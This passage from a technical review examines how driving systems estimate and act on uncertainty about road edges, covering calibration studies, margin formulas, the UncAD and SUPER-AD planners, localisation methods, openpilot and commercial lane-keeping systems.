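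The choice of test streets can inflate any of these scores. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) reports that about 80% of the validation samples in the original nuScenes split lie within 5 metres of a training sample. A network can then partly memorize a street instead of detecting its edges, and scores drop sharply when training and testing use separate areas. For the same reason, margins learned on familiar streets are probably too narrow on unfamiliar ones.

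### Whether stated margins match real errors

Error margins can improve forecasts even when they are the wrong size. A forecasting network can benefit from margins that are always half as large as they should be, as long as they are larger where the map is worse. But a planner that subtracts the margin from the free space needs the correct size. Gu and colleagues left calibration to future work, partly because it is difficult to match predicted points to true points.

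Efrat, Bluvstein and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Local 3D Lane Detection and Uncertainty Estimation*, did measure it, for lane lines. Their network divides the road ahead into tiles of 1.28 by 3 metres, predicts a short line segment in each tile and joins the segments into lanes. It also predicts a variance for each segment's position, angle and height. To test the margins, they sorted the predicted points into groups by stated uncertainty and compared each group's stated error with its real one:

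calibration error = average over groups of |stated error − real error| / stated error

The stated and real errors are both root mean squares, and the deviation between them was 11%. For a group with a stated error of 20 centimetres, a deviation of that size means a real error of about 18 or 22 centimetres.

The accuracy of the error margins depended heavily on how the network was trained. A simpler version measured each error during training only inside the tile containing the true line, so a lane predicted two tiles away never counted as a large error. That version had a calibration error of 60%, and the largest errors it predicted were only about 40% as large as the largest real ones. The better version first assembled complete lanes and then measured their distance from the true lanes. The margins were realistic only when both training and testing included large errors.

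After training, Efrat and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the variances, using 5,000 separate images. The test was fairly demanding because it used winding rural roads, while the training had been mostly on motorways. The average sideways error was 14 centimetres up to 30 metres ahead and 45 centimetres from 30 to 80 metres.

The 11% applies to lane lines, and a grassy verge is harder to locate than a painted line. The figure is also an average for typical errors. A planner near a drop needs an estimate of how often the error exceeds two or three times the stated margin. That frequency can differ greatly between two sets of margins with the same calibration error.

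Radar offers a way to check a camera's road edge. Kingery and Song (2023), in *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs*, fit a single curve to the scattered reflections on each side of the road:

β₁(x² + y²) + β₂x + β₃y + β₄ = 0

The method models the road edge as a circular arc, or as a straight line if the coefficient β₁ is zero. It keeps a probability distribution over the curve's four coefficients and updates it with each new scan. Because the coefficients describe the whole edge, errors at neighbouring points are correlated.

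They tested the method on three drives along kerbed roads:

| Drive | Mean error, left / right | Failures, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, 300 m | 7.4 / 10.7 cm | 0% / 1.0% |
| Straight and curved, 500 m | 9.4 / 11.0 cm | 1.1% / 8.0% |
| Straight, with roadside clutter and a driveway, 220 m | 7.5 / 10.0 cm | 0.6% / 14.0% |

A mean error of at most 11 centimetres would fit easily within the clearance of a normal lane, but it leaves out two kinds of error. Kingery and Song first subtracted the average offset over each drive, because the reference points were about 20 centimetres closer to the road than the radar reflections and the satellite positioning could also be off. A car has no such reference while driving, so an uncorrected offset of 20 centimetres would be larger than the remaining error. Kingery and Song also excluded failures, where the method gave no estimate or one far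 from the average.

Some of those failures came from reflections off roadside objects, which pulled the far end of the curve away from the kerb. Others occurred at junctions and driveways, where the kerb bends away from the road and a single arc no longer fits.

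## Planning, localisation and driver assistance with an uncertain road edge

A planner can use the predicted scale b of a road-edge point to work out how far the car should stay from it. Under a Laplace distribution, the true edge lies more than m metres closer to the car than predicted with a probability of ½ exp(−m/b). If the developer accepts a crossing probability of p, the margin is

m = b × ln(1/(2p))

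For b = 10 centimetres and p = 0.001, the margin is 62 centimetres. A Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation, 14 centimetres, gives only 44 centimetres because it makes large errors rarer. The gap widens as the accepted probability falls:

| Accepted crossing probability | Laplace margin | Gaussian margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39 cm | 33 cm |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62 cm | 44 cm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85 cm | 53 cm |

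The choice of distribution therefore matters most beside a drop or a wall, where a developer would want the smallest p. The choice is also hardest to check there, because an error that occurs once in 10,000 edge points appears only about ten times in 100,000 independent test points.

### Slowing down, moving over or stopping

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres on each side. With p = 0.001, that is enough as long as b is no more than 12 centimetres. If b is 15 centimetres on both sides, the required margin grows to 93 centimetres and the planner has no permitted path. But a car in the middle of the lane has only about a 1 in 300 chance of crossing the edge on each side, so the planner needs a better response than braking hard.

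Moving over works if the position of one edge is known more precisely than the other. Suppose the left edge is a painted line with b = 5 centimetres and the right edge is a grassy verge with b = 15 centimetres. The margins are then 31 and 93 centimetres, and both fit into the 1.5 metres of free space if the planner shifts the car at least 18 centimetres left of centre. If there is oncoming traffic beyond the line, the left margin has to allow for that too.

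A developer can also accept a different probability for each edge. For the verge with b = 15 centimetres, a probability of 1 in 100 gives a margin of 59 centimetres, and the car can stay in the middle. If the same edge borders a drop and the accepted probability is only 1 in 10,000, the margin is 1.28 metres. Setting the margin this way requires a map that shows what lies beyond the edge as well as where the edge is.

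Slowing down shortens the stretch of road edge that the car must locate, even though speed does not appear in the formula. At a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 4 metres from 20 km/h, not counting reaction time. An error of one pixel column shifts an edge sideways about six times as far at 24 metres as at 4. The extra frames that a slower car records help less. At ten frames per second, a car records 14 frames over 20 metres at 50 km/h and 36 at 20 km/h. With a standard deviation of 20 centimetres per frame and a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the extra frames reduce the standard deviation of the average only from 14.6 to 14.3 centimetres.

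Stopping is the last resort, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A planner that stopped the car whenever b exceeded 12 centimetres could also stop it on many country lanes.

The value of p applies to one point on the edge. If a car used its entire margin at 100 points with independent errors, the chance of crossing at least once would be nearly 10%. Most cars stay well clear of the limit on most of the road, so the real figure would be much lower. But the formula covers only errors in the edge's position, and the margin must also allow for steering errors.

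### Discarding paths near an uncertain edge

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, gave end-to-end planners a way to avoid uncertain edges. Their add-on works with planners that draw an online map on the way to a path, and it has four steps:

1. Estimate: the network draws the map as up to 100 lines of 20 points, with a Laplace centre and scale for both coordinates of every point.
2. Forecast: it predicts how other road users will move, using map features that include the scales.
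3. Propose: it produces several candidate paths with confidence scores for the current command, which is to turn left, turn right or go straight.
4. Discard: it sets a path's score to zero if the path runs through the uncertain zone around a road edge, or if a collision with a road user or a predicted edge is likely. The car takes the path with the highest remaining score.

Yang and colleagues also introduced the drivable area conflict rate, the share of a path's time steps at which at least one corner of the car lies outside the drivable area. If a path has six steps and a corner is over the kerb in the last two, its rate is 33%. A corner one centimetre over the kerb counts as much as a car standing on the pavement, and the measure misses a traffic island that lies under the car but not under any of its corners.

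They added UncAD to two planners, VAD and SparseDrive, and tested them on nuScenes:

| | VAD | VAD with UncAD | SparseDrive | SparseDrive with UncAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area conflict rate | 1.39% | 0.80% | 1.06% | 0.88% |
| Collision rate, average | 0.23% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Collision rate at 1 second | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Mean distance from the human driver's path | 0.72 m | 0.62 m | 0.61 m | 0.60 m |

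VAD's collision rate at one second rose, although the average over three seconds fell. The first second matters more than the later ones because the car drives that part of the path before a new plan can do much to correct it. But the validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so the rise amounts to roughly two frames and the fall in the average to about four. The drop in the conflict rate is more reliable because it corresponds to about 35 frames, although neighbouring frames show the same streets and so aren't independent.

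Much of that drop came before the planner discarded any paths. When Yang and colleagues added only the first step to VAD, the conflict rate fell from 1.39% to 1.01%, while the collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.25%. Using the uncertainty in forecasting and planning cut the collision rate to 0.19%, with a conflict rate of 1.06%. Discarding risky paths then brought both rates to their final values. This last step also rejects paths that are too close to a predicted edge, regardless of the edge's uncertainty, so some of the step's benefit may come from a simple distance check.

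All of these figures come from replaying recordings. Each three-second plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so a planner that drifts towards the kerb in every plan never has to continue from where that drift would have taken the car. Other road users also follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. Many nuScenes test streets lie within a few metres of training streets, so the map and its scales are probably better than they would be in a new town.

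### When more uncertainty lowers the rated risk

To find paths that run through an uncertain zone, UncAD reuses the expression from its training loss. For one coordinate, a path point at distance d from the predicted edge gets the value

ln(2b) + d/b

and a lower value counts as a higher risk. The rule can be compared with the Laplace probability that the true edge is closer than the path point, which is ½ exp(−d/b). Here are both for a point half a metre from the predicted edge, with distances in metres:

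| Scale b | Value of the rule | Chance that the path point is beyond the true edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3.39 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 m | 1.00 | 18% |
| 2 m | 1.64 | 39% |

The rule rates the edge with a scale of half a metre as the most dangerous, although the car is twice as likely to cross the edge with a scale of 2 metres. If the planner discarded every path with a value below 1.5, it would reject the path for the half-metre scale and accept the path for the 2-metre scale.

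This happens because the rule measures how likely the edge is to run through the path point. A very uncertain edge could be almost anywhere, so no single point is especially likely. For a given distance d, the rated risk is highest when the scale b equals d, and it falls as b grows beyond that. The rule also doesn't account for which side of the edge the point is on, so a point half a metre onto the pavement gets the same value as a point half a metre inside the road.

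How much harm this does depends on the scales the network predicts. At half a metre from the edge, the rated risk falls with growing uncertainty only for scales above half a metre, which probably occur mainly behind parked vehicles and far ahead, where a driver would want the most caution. Replacing the rule with the crossing probability would solve the problem without changing the network.

### A confidence for every patch of ground

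A planner that relies on map lines also gets no uncertainty estimate where the network draws no line, because the estimates are attached to points on the lines. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates uncertainty for every cell of a bird's-eye view, using only cameras.

Their network uses logit sampling and averages the softmax values over many draws for each cell. The software then adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get p, and computes the entropy H of the choice between drivable and non-drivable, which runs from 0 to 1. The cell's safety score is

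S = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

Suppose the drivable class's logit in a cell is 2 higher than that of the only other class. Softmax then gives the drivable class a probability of 0.88. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability over many draws is about 0.72, and S falls from 0.68 to 0.53. A score of 0.5 means the network gives no information about whether the cell is drivable.

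H depends only on p, so a cell with a higher p always has a higher S. The second formula therefore only moves the scores of doubtful cells closer to 0.5, without changing which of two cells looks safer. Uncertainty affects the score earlier, when averaging the draws lowers p.

The planner, based on DiffusionDrive, scores each candidate path by the lowest S along it and discards any path that crosses a non-drivable cell. An average along the path would hide a short excursion over the kerb, as the precision score did in the KITTI-ROAD driving test. However, an error in one cell can rule out a good path.

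Ryu and colleagues chose the NAVSIM benchmark partly because nuScenes consists mostly of simple, straight driving. They also report results for a subset of difficult and safety-critical scenes:

| Planner | Sensors | Stayed in the drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and LiDAR | 79.0% | 66.2 |
| WoTE | Cameras and LiDAR | 82.2% | 67.3 |
| SUPER-AD | Cameras | 83.8% | 69.7 |

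SUPER-AD did best without LiDAR, but it still left the drivable area in about one in six of these scenes. In the full test set, it left the area in about 3% of scenes. There, it led DiffusionDrive by only 0.3 points on the same overall score and was slightly behind on an older version.

A comparison of simpler versions on the difficult scenes shows how much the uncertainty contributed:

| Camera-only version | Overall score |
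|---|---|
| Basic planner | 59.7 |
| With uncertain map lines | 59.0 |
| With a segmented map, no uncertainty | 66.6 |
| With a segmented map and its uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With a lane-following rule as well | 69.7 |

The segmented map accounts for 6.9 of the 9.5 points gained between the basic planner and the version with uncertainty, and the uncertainty accounts for the other 2.6. Uncertain map lines did not help, contrary to the results of Yang and colleagues. The comparison does not settle which kind of map is better, because the two teams used different planners and benchmarks, and Ryu and colleagues had designed the approach that competed with uncertain map lines.

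A planner that avoids uncertain ground may leave its lane to reach a more certain patch. To counter this, Ryu and colleagues used the lane-following rule to train theirs to stay near the lane centre wherever the human driver did. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 95.8% to 97.4%, while the share in which the car stayed in the drivable area fell from 84.6% to 83.8%.

SUPER-AD covers only aleatoric uncertainty. If the network has never seen fresh concrete, it could give the concrete a high drivable score with a small standard deviation. NAVSIM also tests single plans in recorded scenes where other road users do not react, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the nuScenes test.

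### Locating the car by uncertain borders

A car with a prepared map can get the road edge from the map instead of its cameras, but it must know its own position on the map. A 20-centimetre error in that position shifts every mapped kerb by the same amount relative to the car. Many localisation systems reduce this error by matching the mapped lane borders to the camera image, so the accuracy of segmented edges still matters.

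Petek, Sirohi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Monocular Localization in Sparse HD Maps Leveraging Multi-Task Uncertainty Estimation*, localised a vehicle using one camera and a map that contained only lane borders and traffic lights. Their network labels the drivable area and outputs evidence for each class instead of using softmax. To get probabilities, the method adds 1 to each class's evidence and divides by the total. Evidence of 1 and 0 for two classes gives probabilities of 67% and 33%, and so does evidence of 199 and 99, but the second pair indicates much less uncertainty.

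Petek and colleagues extract lane borders from uncertainty maps, where class boundaries appear as lines of high uncertainty. They choose the threshold that best separates high uncertainty from low and keep the high-uncertainty pixels that belong to the road. They then give each image pixel a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest border, adjusted by the predicted probabilities. The software projects the map's lane borders into the image from an assumed camera position, adds up the penalties where they land, and adjusts that position to minimise the total. This method doesn't require matching individual border pixels to points on the map.

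To test this on single images, they shifted and rotated the starting position at random and counted a success if the final error was below 0.5 metres sideways and 2.5 degrees in heading:

| Largest starting error | Success without uncertainty | Success with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m and 2.5° | 52% | 78% |
| 0.75 m and 5° | 49% | 68% |
| 1 m and 7.5° | 45% | 57% |

Using uncertainty helped in every case, partly because it revealed more borders, such as the edges of parking areas. But the starting position in the first row already counted as a success, so any failure there means that matching a single image made the position worse. This happened about a fifth of the time, even with uncertainty.

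The full system combines successive images with the car's measured motion and with traffic lights. Over a 2.6-kilometre sequence with simulated motion data, the mean position error was 19 centimetres sideways and 45 centimetres along the road. Lane borders hardly constrain the position along a straight road because they look the same as the car moves forwards, so the system had to wait for a traffic light or a change in the lanes to correct that position. The mean heading error of one degree shifts the estimated position of a kerb 20 metres ahead sideways by 35 centimetres, which is more than the shift from the sideways position error.

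Newer systems are far more accurate, at least on familiar datasets. *U-ViLAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a localisation network from the Chinese company Baidu. The network turns camera images and a detailed map into bird's-eye views and compares every cell of one with every cell of the other. It predicts an uncertainty for each camera cell, so that hidden or ambiguous stretches of road count for less. From the comparison it estimates a rough position and the uncertainty of that position, then tests many candidate positions nearby.

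In one scene, the network drew a kerb continuing straight where it turned left, and the predicted uncertainty was highest there. On nuScenes, with the map shifted by up to 2 metres, using this uncertainty reduced the mean sideways error from 5.0 to 4.0 centimetres. Including the uncertainty of the rough position mainly reduced larger errors. Without it, the mean error along the road rose only from 14.0 to 14.4 centimetres, but the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose from 15.8 to 18.4 centimetres.

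Baidu has also tested the system on its fleets. On its own dataset, which has more junctions, congestion and roads under viaducts, the mean sideways error was 11 centimetres and the root mean square error was 13.6 centimetres. With a Gaussian distribution and p = 0.001, a planner would need a margin of 42 centimetres for the position error alone, compared with 15 centimetres on nuScenes.

The assumption that localisation errors are Gaussian is doubtful in bad conditions. Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested camera localisation on drives in sunshine, at night and in snow. In poor weather and light, the errors were not Gaussian, and a mixture of several Gaussians predicted them better.

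A planner that assumes a single Gaussian error can keep too small a margin. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in 90% of images and 30 centimetres in the other 10%. The overall standard deviation is 10.6 centimetres, so the planner would keep a margin of 33 centimetres to limit the chance of a larger error on one side to 0.1%. The true chance is 1.4%, or 14 times the accepted value. Nearly all of these larger errors come from the bad images, so they would tend to occur together, for example on the same snowy night.

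### What cars on the road do

Openpilot, comma's driver-assistance software, is the best-documented product because its code is public. Its network has long predicted how uncertain a road edge is. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outside description of the code, the older model output lane lines, road edges and the driving path, with standard deviations for each. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma trains the newer networks, whose lane-line and road-edge outputs also use a loss based on the Laplace distribution.

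Older versions of openpilot used such confidence values for steering. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes how the planner averaged the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted directly by the network, with confidence scores as the weights. When the lane lines became faint, the car relied more on the predicted path. The low confidence did not make it widen a margin or slow down.

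Goff and colleagues confirm that steering no longer uses lane lines or road edges, so a large standard deviation for a road edge does not directly affect where the car goes. *openpilot 0.10*, comma's release notes from 2025, reports that a separate optimiser no longer turns the network's output into a steering path. That optimiser would have been the natural place to subtract a margin. The network still represents uncertainty about the path itself, using five candidate paths in training, each with its own spread.

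Steering by a strict margin would be hard with edges this uncertain. A related network that comma uses to check its simulator misplaced lane lines by 16 centimetres on average. For a Laplace distribution, the mean absolute error equals b, so with p = 0.001 the margin would be 99 centimetres, more than a car has on each side in a normal lane. The average probably includes distant stretches of line, where errors are larger. Because openpilot copies human paths, it can stay near the middle of the lane without locating the edge exactly, but it has no explicit limit on the probability of crossing the edge.

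A separate safety layer limits how quickly a wrong steering command can move the car sideways. According to the codebase analysis, even a wrong command at full strength takes about 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre. At constant sideways acceleration, the car would use up 75 centimetres of clearance in just under 0.8 seconds, so the driver has to notice and correct the error in that time. The limit is the same whether or not the road edge is certain.

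Commercial lane keeping also depends on the driver, but outsiders can see much less of how it works. According to the *Lane Assist* page of Tesla's Model Y manual, one kind of steering intervention operates only at 48 to 140 km/h on major roads with "clearly visible lane markings". The Model S version of the page describes corrective steering when the car approaches the edge of the road. A driver can understand these conditions, but they do not show how confident the software has to be before it steers.

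For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) collected 389 hours of driving with 62 production car models, recording dashcam video and the cars' internal messages through the diagnostic port. They had to reverse-engineer many of the messages to read them. In an example from heavy rain, the messages give the state of each lane line only as a category, such as solid or faded, and show when lane keeping was active. Such categories show when a system lost a line, but not how many centimetres of error it allowed for. For some makes, including Ford and Kia, the dataset's overview lists no lane-detection signal.

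Lane-keeping systems also hand control back to the driver for reasons other than losing the line. Wang and colleagues point out that disengagements can result from how a system combines its sensors or interacts with the driver. We therefore can't infer a car's confidence threshold from a recording of it ceasing to steer in the rain. They describe lane-keeping software as proprietary and note that manufacturers seldom share their failure logs.

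A driverless robotaxi cannot hand control to a person in the car, so its planner has to slow down, move over or stop by itself. Waymo has described the layer that checks each proposed path, and Autoware publishes the code that enlarges a vehicle's outline to allow for errors in its estimated position. Robotaxi companies have mostly not disclosed how much extra room their vehicles leave beside an uncertain kerb, or how much uncertainty makes them stop.
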